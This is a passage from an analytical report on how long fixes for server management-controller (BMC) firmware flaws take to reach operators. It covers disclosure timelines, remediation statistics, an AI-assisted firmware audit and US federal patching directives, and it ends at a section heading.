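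Other makers have shipped every unit of a product with the same password. Moore counted at least 1,442 Dell controllers that still had such a password, 1,138 based on AMI or ASRock firmware, 241 from Supermicro and 241 from Lenovo or IBM. In addition, 13,669 devices proved their identity with private keys that anyone could extract from published firmware. All units running the same firmware share a key, so a connection secured with it is poor evidence of which machine is at the other end.

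### Current firmware and an unchanged password

Moore also recorded the firmware version of the 694 controllers. This breakdown is more recent and more detailed than either of the 2022 surveys, but it covers only controllers that had already failed one security test.

The security company Tenable lists 2.75 as the first iLO 4 version with fixes for Ripple20, a group of networking code flaws made public in 2020. Hulshof gives 2.79 as the latest iLO 4 version at the time of the Dutch institute's 2022 case.

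| iLO 4 firmware | State of the firmware | Controllers | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2.40 | lacks the fix for the 2017 login flaw | 26 | 3.7% |
| 2.61 and 2.70 | has the 2017 fix but not the Ripple20 fixes | 90 | 13.0% |
| 2.77 and 2.78 | has both | 90 | 13.0% |
| 2.80 and 2.81 | newer than the latest version in the 2022 case | 74 | 10.7% |
| 2.82 | the last version HPE shipped | 269 | 38.8% |
| Other or unrecorded | mixed | 145 | 20.9% |

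At least 26 of the controllers were still open to the 2017 login flaw nine years later. But 343, almost half, ran version 2.80 or later. These are old servers, so the organisations running them had almost certainly updated the firmware since the 2022 case, even though they had never changed the passwords.

An update replaces the controller's code and normally keeps its accounts, because administrators would otherwise lose access to every server they updated. The 269 controllers on version 2.82 would have passed any audit that compared version numbers with HPE's latest release, but an attacker who obtained the factory password could still have logged in with full rights. Conversely, a controller with old firmware may have a strong password. Moore doesn't give the versions for the other 7,147 iLO 4 controllers in the comparison, so it's impossible to tell whether owners who neglect passwords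 also tend to neglect firmware.

Moore's six recommendations to operators in the talk include switching off IPMI, setting a unique username and password on every device, and separating controllers from one another on the network. Installing firmware updates is not among them, although runZero, in its own notice about the research, tells customers to set up a formal patching process.

### End of support

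Version 2.82 is the last that HPE shipped for iLO 4. While a maker still supports a product, it can be expected to release more fixes. After support ends, a controller on the last version still has every fix the maker released, and an inventory may still list it as current, but flaws found later may never be fixed.

Moore's research found new flaws in iLO 4, including one that an attacker could use without logging in. The example code Moore published came from version 2.30, so it doesn't show whether all of these flaws are also in 2.82. If any are, the owners of those 269 servers have no newer version to install unless HPE makes an exception.

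An owner's support can end before the maker stops supporting the product. ServeTheHome's *Tens of Thousands of Outdated HPE iLO Interfaces Exposed to the Internet* points out that HPE puts support behind a paywall, and that many older servers may not have received the latest firmware before their contracts ran out. An expired contract makes an existing fix harder to get, which lengthens the operator's interval, O, in patch latency. The owner can shorten it again by paying, but only while the maker still releases firmware.

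Thousands of servers in company networks in 2026 had controllers for which HPE had already released the final firmware. Of the 14,579 HPE controllers that disclosed administrator data in Moore's results, 7,816 (54%) were iLO 4. The true share among HPE servers in use may be lower, because newer controllers may be less likely to disclose the data.

Owners can still change the passwords and network settings of such a controller, but old hardware limits what else they can do. According to Hulshof, HPE servers before Gen10 cannot block the installation of earlier firmware, so someone with sufficient access could replace version 2.82 with an earlier version that has known flaws. The only complete remedy for an unfixed flaw in the controller is to replace the server, and few companies would do that just to fix the controller.

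## Disclosure histories: how long a fix takes to reach the server owner

A controller may run old firmware because its operator never installed a fix, or because the server maker never released one. Scans don't show which happened, but a flaw's published history sometimes does. It may include the date the firmware supplier corrected its code, which ends interval S in patch latency, and the date a server maker released an update, which ends interval M. Suppliers' dates are usually easy to find, but server makers' dates are harder to find because each maker publishes its own notices.

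### AMI's MegaRAC flaw of 2025

CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, has one of the better-documented disclosure histories. MegaRAC let software running on a server send Redfish requests to the server's own controller over an internal link without a login. According to the *July 2 Advisory* (2025) from Censys, a company that scans the internet, the firmware identified these requests by their headers, the lines of addressing information at the top of a web request. The sender writes those lines, so anyone who could reach the controller's Redfish service could forge one and get in with full rights. AMI gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

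| Date | Event | Days from disclosure |
|---|---|---:|
| 5 December 2022 | Eclypsium discloses a first group of MegaRAC flaws | −827 |
| 20 July 2023 | Eclypsium discloses more, including a login bypass through forged headers | −600 |
| 11 March 2025 | CVE-2024-54085 becomes public | 0 |
| 25 June 2025 | CISA lists it as exploited | 106 |
| 2 July 2025 | Censys counts 4,110 exposed devices that probably run MegaRAC | 113 |

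Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* gives the dates of the earlier disclosures. Eclypsium's researchers found the 2025 flaw while studying AMI's fix for the header flaw of July 2023. An owner who installed the 2023 fix immediately was probably still open to a very similar attack for the next 600 days. Patch latency excludes those days because it starts when a flaw is disclosed.

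AMI had patches ready when the 2025 flaw became public on 11 March, so S was zero or less. Any delay after that date came from the server makers and the operators. The year in the CVE number suggests that somebody reserved it before the end of 2024, which would have given AMI at least ten weeks to work on the fix privately.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that CISA has evidence attackers have used. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, CVE-2024-54085 was the first BMC flaw to enter it. CISA gave federal agencies until 16 July to act. No details of the attacks were public at the time of the listing, so the 106 days show only how long CISA took to list the flaw, and the attacks may have begun much earlier. The figure still gives a rough idea of how much time owners had. A controller with a latency of 155 days, as in the earlier worked example, would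 have remained vulnerable for 49 days after the listing.

### What the server makers did

In its coverage of the disclosure, SecurityWeek reported that Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Lenovo, Asus and ASRock. HPE's iLO controllers run HPE's own firmware, so the affected HPE servers must be models that use AMI's firmware instead. By the time of that report, two of the four server makers appeared to have published an advisory. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also lists nine products from the storage company NetApp.

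| Company | Part in the chain | Earliest known advisory |
|---|---|---|
| AMI | firmware supplier | at disclosure, with fixes in versions 12.7 and 13.5 |
| HPE | server maker | at disclosure |
| Lenovo | server maker | at disclosure |
| NetApp | storage maker | 28 March 2025, 17 days later |
| Asus | server maker | none at disclosure |
| ASRock | server maker | none at disclosure |

NetApp's date comes from its advisory number. These are all advisory dates, not firmware release dates. A maker can publish an advisory before its update is ready, or cover only some models at first. For HPE and Lenovo, M may have been close to zero on some models. For Asus and ASRock it was probably longer, but the lack of an advisory on the first day doesn't show how much longer. The NVD record has no firmware release date for any server maker, and no fixed version for the nine NetApp products.

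An owner would also have had trouble working out which makers to ask. SecurityWeek named eleven companies whose devices contain AMI's BMC technology. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, an Ars Technica article from June 2025, named ten server makers known to use the affected product line. The two lists cover fifteen companies in total, with only six on both, and neither includes NetApp. A listed company's servers do not necessarily all have the flaw, since a maker may use AMI's firmware in one product line and other firmware in another.

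### A web-server fix that never arrived

AMI's customers at least knew in March 2025 that they were waiting for a fix. With lighttpd, a small open-source web server that some BMC firmware includes, the delay began earlier in the supply chain. The lighttpd developers fixed a flaw in 2018, but in 2024 the firmware-security company Binarly found the unfixed code in BMC firmware on servers that companies were still shipping.

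Slashdot's *Hackable Intel and Lenovo Hardware That Went Undetected For 5 Years*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro shipped the affected hardware. A remote attacker could use the flaw to obtain security-critical information. That is less serious than a takeover, but the information can help with another attack. Some of the hardware will never receive a fix.

The corrected code was free to download for the whole six years, so the difficulty of writing a fix cannot explain the delay. A firmware supplier or server maker had to notice the fix and add it to the BMC code. An operator who installed every BMC update on release day would still have had the flaw, because the updates contained the old web server.

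Measuring the delay from Binarly's 2024 disclosure makes it look six years shorter than measuring from lighttpd's 2018 fix. The earlier date is better for judging risk, because lighttpd's source code is public and an attacker who read the change could have worked out what it fixed. A list of the components in each firmware image, with their version numbers, would have let owners check whether their version of lighttpd predated the fix.

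### Cisco's controller flaw of April 2026

Cisco makes both its servers and the firmware for their BMC, the Integrated Management Controller (IMC). Fixes do not have to pass from a supplier to a server maker, so S and M are a single interval.

On 2 April 2026, Network World's *Cisco fixes critical IMC auth bypass present in many products* reported that Cisco had released patches for CVE-2026-20093, a flaw in its Integrated Management Controller (IMC). The controller mishandled password-change requests, so an attacker could reset the password of any account, including an administrator's, without logging in. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10 and describes four less serious flaws that Cisco disclosed with it. The table shows what owners of the main affected products had to do about the password flaw. NFVIS is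 Cisco's software platform for running network functions on a server.

| Product | Affected software | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| UCS C-Series M5 and M6 | IMC 4.2 and earlier | move to a newer release line |
| UCS C-Series M5 | IMC 4.3 | 4.3(2.260007) |
| UCS C-Series M6 | IMC 4.3 | 4.3(6.260017) |
| UCS C-Series M6 | IMC 6.0 | 6.0(2.260044) |
| UCS E-Series M3 | IMC 3.2 and earlier | 3.2.17 |
| UCS E-Series M6 | IMC 4.15 and earlier | 4.15.3 |
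| 5000 Series ENCS | NFVIS 4.15 and earlier | 4.15.5 |
| Catalyst 8300 Series Edge | NFVIS 4.16 and earlier | move to a fixed release |
| Catalyst 8300 Series Edge | NFVIS 4.18 | 4.18.3, dated April 2026 |

For most of these products, Cisco accounted for almost none of the delay after disclosure. The Catalyst fix is dated only by month, so it may have come some weeks after the others.

Cisco's ownership of the whole stack did less to shorten the operator's interval, O. Owners of C-Series servers on IMC 4.2 could not install a small correction; they had to move to a newer release line and take its other changes too. On the ENCS and Catalyst machines, the controller's fix comes only as part of an upgrade to the entire NFVIS platform. The flaw also affects 24 kinds of Cisco appliance built on C-Series servers, such as firewall managers and video-meeting servers, if the controller's interface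 is exposed. Someone who bought one to manage firewalls may not know it contains a BMC.

The history does not include the date Cisco learned of the flaw. A company that controls both the fix and the announcement can hold the announcement until the fix is ready, so the delay between them will look short even if the fix took a year. Owners still benefit, because attackers get no public description of the flaw before the patch exists. HPE and Dell also control the firmware of their main controllers, and both were among the makers whose flaws were described in runZero's 2026 research. Many of those flaws became public before they were fixed.

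### Flaws presented before the fixes

Kerner (2026) reported from the DEF CON conference, in *Out of band, out of mind*, that the flaws were "largely unpatched" when Moore presented that research in August. Moore left one part of the talk out of the DEF CON slides "while the vendors catch up on disclosure". But the scanner Moore released at the same time can partly automate some of the new login bypasses, and the Black Hat slides explain how several of them work. Owners needed a way to find vulnerable controllers, but attackers could use the same material, and in many cases no update existed to stop them.

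On 15 September, Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's implementation of IPMI that allowed an attacker to bypass the login and gain higher privileges. Moore lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud operators among the companies that use OpenBMC. TechSpot reported that flaws in the IPMI login sequence affected OpenBMC-based systems from H3C and NVIDIA, and also HPE's and Supermicro's controllers.

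runZero's general notice lists eight affected implementations:

- OpenBMC
- Supermicro IPMI
- HPE iLO
- Dell iDRAC
- AMI MegaRAC
- Raritan
- H3C HDM
- Fujitsu

On 4 December 2026, 80 days after the OpenBMC disclosure and 116 days after Kerner's report, the notice still listed no fixed version for any of them. Makers may still have released fixes, because the notice refers owners to the makers' own advisories and runZero may not have added versions as they came out. The evidence shows only that, four months after the talk, an owner could not learn from the discoverer's notice which firmware was safe.

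Two other OpenBMC flaws in 2026 give an idea of how quickly a maker can release a fix. IBM, which uses OpenBMC in its Power servers, reserved a CVE number for one flaw on 27 April and published it on 27 May, with a fix in firmware version FW1110.20 (Lutra Security, *Open BMC Denial of Service*, 2026). IBM may have begun its private work on the flaw before reserving the number, so the fix may have taken longer than those 30 days. The other flaw, CVE-2026-7868, let read-only users make themselves administrators. In its *Security Bulletin* for that flaw, IBM lists FW1110.20 as affected and tells customers to install FW1110.30, so owners who had promptly installed the May fix had to update again.

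### NVIDIA's review and runZero's AI-assisted audit

Server makers and operators sometimes look for flaws in their suppliers' firmware. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 AI servers depend on BMCs, had its security team examine a widely used AMI firmware package. The team had no source code and worked from an image taken off a device. It found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits. This work was presented in 2023, according to Moore's list of earlier research.

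One flaw was that the firmware stopped comparing usernames at the first wrong character. The response time therefore revealed how many characters were right, and an attacker could work out a valid name one character at a time. Another flaw let an attacker run code on the controller during a login attempt, without a valid password. The flaws were easier to exploit because the firmware lacked several protections that are standard on ordinary computers, such as loading code at unpredictable memory addresses.

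NVIDIA sent its results to AMI, which patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its other customers. NVIDIA also issued its own CVE numbers so that its customers could act before AMI's formal process finished. A large company with a skilled security team can evidently speed up the process for its own machines and check that the supplier's patches work, while a small server maker may have to wait for AMI and trust the result. Separate numbering also means that one flaw may have two CVE entries, which makes flaws harder to count.

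CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, has done similar work. In June 2026, Supermicro credited CoreWeave's red team, which attacks systems to test them, with finding a high-severity flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware. An attacker needed administrator rights to exploit the flaw. At least some companies that run AI hardware are therefore examining their controllers closely.

Moore's team used AI models to search far more firmware than either company, covering 282 versions from 40 vendors. Software unpacked each image and translated its machine code into something closer to source code. The models read this code and recorded possible flaws, and the team used a further step to try to rule out each one. The team tested those that remained on emulated or real controllers and used its scanner to find out how common the flaws were on live networks.

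| Result of the audit | Number |
|---|---:|
| Leads recorded | 620 |
| Leads set aside before detailed review | 210 |
| Confirmed findings | 123 |
| Confirmed findings rated critical or high | 23 |
| Draft advisories | 35 |

The research month ran from 1 July to 2 August 2026. The models processed 38 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, mostly by rereading the same material. Half of the tokens were used to measure the flaws in the field, 10% to draft the advisories, and only 6% to develop exploits.

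Most of the 123 confirmed flaws require a valid login, so the total overstates the risk. The audit set aside 210 leads, including 64 default passwords and 45 flaws that were already public. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes one flaw from the audit that was already known. The models had found a way to gain full rights in Lenovo's controller firmware, but the flaw had been in the CVE catalogue since 2024.

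The number could also be too low. Moore gave the same HPE firmware to eight models and checked their answers against a list of twelve flaws and weaknesses. Six of the twelve appeared in every model's results, but two appeared in only one model's, so a team that used a single model would probably have missed something. The audit also confirmed no more than twelve findings for any one vendor, whereas NVIDIA's team had found 18 in a single firmware package. The two teams may have counted differently, but the comparison suggests that the audit was broad and that a longer look at each product would find more.

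### Are AI-assisted searches outpacing the fixes?

Eclypsium's three rounds of MegaRAC research produced eight published flaws in 27 months, while Moore's audit confirmed 123 in about one month. Much of the difference comes from the number of products examined, and Eclypsium had reason to publish only flaws that mattered. But Moore's small team found 23 flaws rated critical or high, which is still about three times as many as Eclypsium published.

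The number of flaws without a fix grows whenever researchers report new ones faster than makers correct them:

change in backlog per month = flaws reported − flaws fixed

If eight makers together fixed five flaws a month, they would need seven months to clear the 35 flaws in Moore's draft advisories. If another team sent them 35 more every three months, the backlog would grow by almost seven flaws a month and reach about 80 after a year. These rates are invented to illustrate why a steady supply of large audits is more of a problem than a single one.

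Flaw counts overstate the work, though. A maker can fix many flaws in one firmware release, so the nine flaws in Supermicro's firmware may not require nine updates. Most of the effort goes into adapting the release to each model and testing it. A run of urgent flaws would overload a maker if they arrived too far apart to share a release, as IBM's two did.

In the 2026 batch, discovery was faster than repair. Moore's team found the flaws in about a month, and many had no fix when the talk took place. It is harder to judge from one batch whether this will last. Makers can use AI to write corrections too, and probably will, but they still have to test the firmware on physical boards, sign it and persuade owners to install it. Writing code faster does little to speed up those steps. I think discovery has sped up more than repair, and that the gap will widen unless makers find a way to test faster.

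Attackers can run the same kind of search by comparing an old firmware image with a new one to find out what the maker corrected, and AI makes that comparison less work. This could make the period after a fix is released more dangerous for operators who are slow to install it.

### What advisories leave out

An advisory usually describes a flaw, lists the affected versions and names the version that corrects it. It rarely gives the date the maker learned of the flaw or the number of machines affected. None of the advisories in these cases shows how many controllers received the update. A maker could count downloads, but an operator may download a file once and install it on ten thousand servers, or never install it.

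Outsiders have trouble telling how many owners have installed a fix. Censys identified 4,110 devices by certificates that AMI appeared to have issued, but it could not reliably tell which firmware they ran, so its count does not distinguish patched devices from unpatched ones. It advised owners to treat any of these devices with a visible Redfish service as potentially vulnerable.

Collecting the advisories takes work, because an owner with servers from five makers has to follow five sets of notices. According to the notes for an Eclypsium podcast about a service that gathers them, sources are inconsistent among vendors, and firmware updates often lag behind the original disclosure.

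Even when records show that an operator installed a fix, the controller may still be vulnerable. Ivanov (2026) reports that Binarly twice bypassed Supermicro's fixes for a flaw in firmware validation, so a controller could have had the latest fix and still needed another.

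## Remediation records: how fast operators install fixes

Measuring the operator's interval, O, directly would require following the same controllers for months and recording when each one changed version. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Moore's 2026 results are a single snapshot. In *Empirical Study on BMC Firmware Vulnerabilities*, Lee, Park and Shin analysed published flaws from 2020 to 2025, not installed machines, and noted how little research there is on BMC firmware security. The nearest substitutes are records of how quickly organisations fix other software, and organisations probably fix BMCs more slowly.

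### Building a remediation curve

A remediation curve plots the share of machines that still lack a fix against time. The analyst chooses a group of machines with the flaw and a start date, then divides the number still unpatched on each later day by the group's original size.

Suppose ten controllers need a fix. The operator installs it on six of them, on days 5, 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100, and the other four still lack it after a year. The curve showing the share of unpatched controllers falls to 60% on day 30 and 40% on day 100, then stays flat. The average time for the six completed fixes is 37.5 days, which looks reasonable but leaves out the four controllers that an attacker could still use.

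If an operator scraps an unpatched server and the analyst counts it as fixed, the operator appears to have patched faster than it did. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use for patients who drop out of a trial, avoids this error by counting such a machine as unpatched until the day it leaves the group and excluding it afterwards.

A simple formula for the curve is:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) · 2^(−t/h)

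S(t) is the share of controllers still unpatched after t days. A share p will never get the fix. In practice, these controllers are in servers that their maker no longer supports or that nobody remembers owning. The remaining share, 1 − p, eventually gets the fix. The half-life of this group, h, is the number of days it takes half of those still waiting to get it.

If 10% of controllers never get patched (p) and the number of other controllers still unpatched halves every 60 days (h), 55% of all controllers would be unpatched after 60 days, 32.5% after 120 days and about 11% after a year. An operator can shorten h by automating updates or running them more often. Neither change lowers p, which falls only if the operator finds lost machines, renews support or replaces old hardware.

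### Verizon's 26% and Qualys' 91%

According to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the telecoms company Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26% of flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The security news site CyberScoop reports that the data came from more than 13,000 organisations and that the median is counted from the day of detection.

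Qualys, a security company that supplied remediation records to Verizon, published a longer analysis of them, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). It covers 1.01 billion records over four years, each running from November to October. In the year to October 2025, organisations closed 91.1% of their records.

The two results probably differ because they count different things. A Qualys record is one flaw on one machine. Verizon's "fully remediated" seems to mean that an organisation fixed a flaw on every affected machine. If each machine had a 91% chance of getting a fix, independently of the others, a company with 14 affected machines would have only a 27% chance of fixing them all. Real failures cluster, so this is only an illustration of how both figures could be true. The 26% figure is more relevant to someone who needs every controller in a data centre to be current.

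The next table gives the share of Qualys' records still open at each point after CISA listed the flaw. The last column applies the formula with p at 9% and h at 15.5 days, chosen to match the 2025 results at days 28 and 364.

| Days after KEV listing | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 | Formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80.4% | 85.8% | 100% |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
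| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 10.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The first row is below 100% because some organisations had installed the fix before CISA listed the flaw.

At three months, the formula gives about half the share Qualys counted. A single half-life can't describe both a laptop that updates itself overnight and a server that must wait for a planned shutdown. If 9% of the records would never close, the half-life of the rest was about 18 days between day 7 and day 28, 54 days over the next two months, and 65 days over the three months after that. An operator who estimated h from the first month would badly underestimate how long the slower machines take.

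That mismatch may be smaller than it looks. The main part of the same Qualys document uses calendar years and puts the share still open at day 90 in 2025 at 11.9%, much closer to the formula. Qualys warns that the two sets of figures may differ slightly, but the gap between 11.9% and 20.6% is larger than that.

The value of p is uncertain too. Between day 280 and day 364 the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, and Qualys concludes that normal work will never fix most of what is left, about 47 million records. Some of this flatness may come from the method. The records for a flaw that CISA listed late in the year may stop before day 364, so the curve would miss later repairs and overstate p. But Qualys also excluded records that customers had marked as "ignored". If those include flaws that owners had decided not to fix, the true p is higher.

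### Did operators slow down?

Organisations did worse in 2025 than in 2024 at every point in the table. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) attributes this to a larger workload. The median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, while the number of records grew by 78% in a year. Abbasi heads the research unit at Qualys, which sells software that automates this work, so the company has a commercial interest in this explanation. The nine-day median also covers only closed records, so it doesn't show whether organisations handled the rest as quickly. But Verizon also found that the median organisation had 50% more KEV flaws to fix than a year earlier, which supports Abbasi's account.

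The staff who look after BMCs usually look after everything else too. When urgent flaws in browsers, firewalls and operating systems increase, these staff can easily postpone fixes for a controller on a closed network.

Verizon's researchers also suggested that there may be a limit to how fast anyone can patch. In a passage quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs*, they call it a possible "speed of light", because organisations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. Qualys' figures hardly changed in four years, with between 58% and 63% of instances still open after the first week. But these are averages over thousands of organisations, so they don't establish a limit. Some organisations must have been faster, and a company with automated updates and identical servers has little reason to expect the same result.

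### The closest match to a BMC

Almost none of this data concerns BMCs. The first BMC flaw entered the KEV catalogue in June 2025, so the first three years of Qualys' records contain none and the fourth contains very few.

Qualys also looked separately at 52 heavily exploited flaws. For laptops and other endpoints, the median time to close a flaw was consistently under 14 days. For infrastructure, such as network equipment, backup systems and application servers, it was often several months:

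| Flaw | Median days to close |
|---|---:|
| Veeam backup credentials | 116 |
| Oracle WebLogic | 125 |
| F5 login bypass | 231 |
| Cisco IOS XE | 232 |

A BMC is more like a Cisco router than a laptop because it runs its maker's own firmware, tends to stay in service for years, and needs administrators to plan its updates. The medians seem to cover only flaws that someone eventually fixed, so each is a rough estimate of h. Based on this evidence, four to eight months is a reasonable starting guess for the half-life in BMC firmware, compared with about two weeks in the general data.

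The guess could be too high or too low. Qualys chose the 52 flaws because their exploitation histories were complete, which favours well-known ones, and the medians for other server software in the set range from 49 days for the Spring4Shell flaw to 530 days for one in ActiveMQ. Attackers were using all of these flaws, so operators had an unusually good reason to patch quickly. Most BMC flaws never get that kind of publicity, and their half-life may well be longer.

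There is even less evidence for p. Among Moore's HPE controllers with factory passwords, which are not a typical group, at least 3.7% still lacked the 2017 login fix nine years later. This figure covers only one point in time, and it excludes servers that companies scrapped without ever updating them.

### Why controller updates wait

An operator can't schedule an update for a controller that is missing from its inventory. Many operators track software with a program inside each server's operating system, but as Moore's slides note, no such program runs on the BMC. The operator has to query each controller over the management network instead, which requires the controller's address and usually a working password.

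Even a controller that responds to a query may report a confusing version number. NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes History* for BlueField, a network card with its own processor and BMC, lists several examples. Because of one bug, version BF-24.10-36 appeared as 02410036, and because of another, BF-25.08-4 appeared as BF-25.08-04. In servers with several cards, NVIDIA's comparison tool sometimes failed to read the firmware version from one of them. NVIDIA has fixed all of these bugs, and none is serious on one machine. But a script that compares version numbers character by character would report an up-to-date card as wrong, and an operator with thousands of servers would have to investigate each false alarm.

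Installing fixes takes more work because makers handle updates differently. Redfish gives operators a common way to send an update, but some makers expect customers to use the maker's own tools. Owners had to manually install Supermicro's fixes for seven high-severity BMC flaws, according to HITB's *Vulnerabilities in Supermicro BMCs could allow for unkillable server rootkits*. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* describes how hard it is to track flaws across OpenBMC and the separate versions that IBM, Intel and Supermicro maintain, so two servers that both run OpenBMC may need different fixes on different dates.

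The operator then has to schedule the update. Many companies allow changes to production servers only during maintenance windows, even though restarting a BMC does not normally stop the host or interrupt customers. They may also combine the BMC update with other firmware that does require a reboot. During the BMC restart, administrators lose remote power control and temperature readings. NVIDIA's release notes for BlueField BMC software describe a deferred update flow, added in version 25.10, which should make it easier to update all of a card's firmware in one planned interruption.

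A failed update is a bigger worry on a BMC than on the host. If an operating system update fails, an administrator can use the BMC to start the server from another disk and repair it. If the BMC's own update fails, the administrator loses that option, and a technician may have to visit the machine unless the board has a spare copy of the firmware. At a hypothetical failure rate of 0.5%, an operator with 10,000 servers would have 50 to repair. Manufacturers don't seem to publish real failure rates, which makes it harder for operators to judge whether caution about updating is justified.

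Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Qualys lists similar causes for the old flaws in its data: critical systems, unclear ownership, ageing designs, limits on when changes can happen and too little automation. It does not say how many of the 47 million open records fall under each cause, so the list is informed opinion.

### Cloudflare's fleet

The internet services company Cloudflare has published one of the few accounts of how a large operator deals with BMC flaws, *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* by Chamorro and Weekly. A supplier had told the company about critical flaws in the controllers of one of its server models, the QuantaGrid D52B. Software on the host could use these flaws to read and write the controller's memory. Cloudflare asked the maker, Quanta, which firmware versions were affected, and only some of the versions in its fleet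 were. Quanta released a patch, which Cloudflare tested and installed on the affected controllers.

The company had other protections in place while it waited:

- Its management networks were reachable only from inside each data centre, through gateway machines and a separate login check.
- It limited which programs on a host could communicate with the BMC.
- It disabled the default accounts and regularly changed the passwords of the others.
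- It logged logins, restarts and firmware changes on every controller.

Cloudflare checked for malicious activity and found none. Most of the causes of delay in the previous section hardly applied to Cloudflare, which knew its server models and firmware versions and could contact the manufacturer directly.

Chamorro and Weekly describe the fix as quick, but they don't give the number of servers or Cloudflare's start and finish dates. Their account is therefore good evidence that a large operator can update its controllers in an organised way, but it doesn't show how long that takes.

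The flaws were also older than the account suggests. Chamorro and Weekly call them new, but link them to the CVE number for Pantsdown, a flaw in ASPEED's controller chips that had been public since January 2019. SC Media's *Three years after Pantsdown, baseboard vulnerability pants are still down* reported that NetApp had dealt with it immediately, while Eclypsium was still finding it on Quanta servers three years later. If Cloudflare's patch arrived around then, some of its controllers had a latency of about three years, even though the company's own part may have taken only weeks, and no improvement in O could have prevented that delay.

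Cloudflare moved to OpenBMC and built its own firmware, which it expected to make patching faster. An operator that does this no longer waits for the server maker, but it has to adapt and test each fix itself. That makes sense for Cloudflare, which has servers in more than 270 cities, but a company with two racks would probably be worse off.

Comparable accounts from GPU clouds are hard to find. Neither CoreWeave's work on Supermicro's firmware nor the case of the GPU rental company in Lava's study includes the date anyone installed a firmware update. Apparently, no public figures for O exist for the operators that matter most to AI governance.

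### US federal deadlines

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to US federal agencies. Three of them bear on BMCs.

| Directive | What agencies must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 22-01 (2021) | fix flaws in the KEV catalogue | set for each flaw |
| BOD 23-02 (2023) | remove management interfaces from the public internet, or control access to them | 14 days from discovery |
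| BOD 26-04 (2026) | fix flaws according to their risk | from three days to the next system upgrade |

The 2023 directive is the only one of the three specifically about management interfaces. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-02 Implementation Guidance* names HP's Integrated Lights-Out as an example of the server interfaces it covers, and accepts interfaces that administrators can reach only through a gateway on a management network. The guidance defines these interfaces as having a dedicated network connection. Read literally, that definition might exclude a BMC that shares the host's port, though it is hard to believe CISA intended this. The directive is about exposure, so an agency can comply without updating any firmware. The 14-day limit is realistic for changing a network rule, but it starts only when somebody discovers the interface.

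BOD 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, replaces a single approach to exploited flaws with a set of priorities. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the urgency of a fix depends on four questions:

- Is the machine publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control or only partial control?

If all four answers point to high risk, the agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether attackers have already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that a CISA official said three high-risk answers are enough to trigger the three-day limit. Tenable notes that the limit can apply even to a machine that is not publicly exposed,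 if the flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives an attacker total control.

AMI's 2025 flaw would therefore fall under the three-day limit both on the internet and on a closed management network. Under the older rules, agencies had 21 days to fix it. Many of the flaws that Moore's team found in 2026 give an attacker total control but are not in the catalogue, so agencies would have more time to fix them on a closed network.

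Operators usually take much longer than three days to install fixes. In Qualys' data for the year to October 2025, 68% of KEV records were still open after a week. In the calendar-year figures, about a third would have missed even the old 21-day limit. CISA expects agencies to make up the time by postponing less urgent work. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley of runZero, who used to run CISA's KEV section, wrote on LinkedIn that three-day deadlines would probably be frequent and that he was "dubious" more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

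The new limits become binding on 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive. Agencies also had 60 days to revise their procedures for common flaws, a deadline separate from the limits for installing fixes.

The directives bind civilian agencies of the executive branch, but do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Federal contractors are not directly bound, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems. A private GPU cloud with no federal work does not have to follow any of the three directives, although CISA encourages all organisations to do so.

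It is too early for anyone to have measured compliance with the 2026 limits. BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress on KEV flaws, but SecurityWeek notes that it did not penalise those that missed a deadline. There seem to be no public figures for how many federal BMCs had the AMI fix by the July 2025 deadline, or how many management interfaces agencies have removed from the internet since 2023. CISA can check for exposed interfaces itself because it scans agencies' public addresses. For controllers on closed networks, CISA depends on agencies' reports, which can cover only the controllers in their inventories.

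## Reported attacks on controllers

Few attacks on BMCs are publicly known, and the evidence for most of them is weak. Moore's August 2026 history of them includes HPE's 2017 login flaw, the JungleSec ransomware of 2018, the iLOBleed implant of 2021 and the 2025 KEV listing of AMI's flaw. The KEV listing shows that somebody exploited AMI's flaw, but not how often. Moore calls HPE's 2017 flaw the "single most exploited iLO bug" but gives no number of attacks. The evidence is better for JungleSec and for ransom notes on controllers' login pages. It is strongest for iLOBleed, because researchers obtained the malicious firmware.

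### Ransom demands

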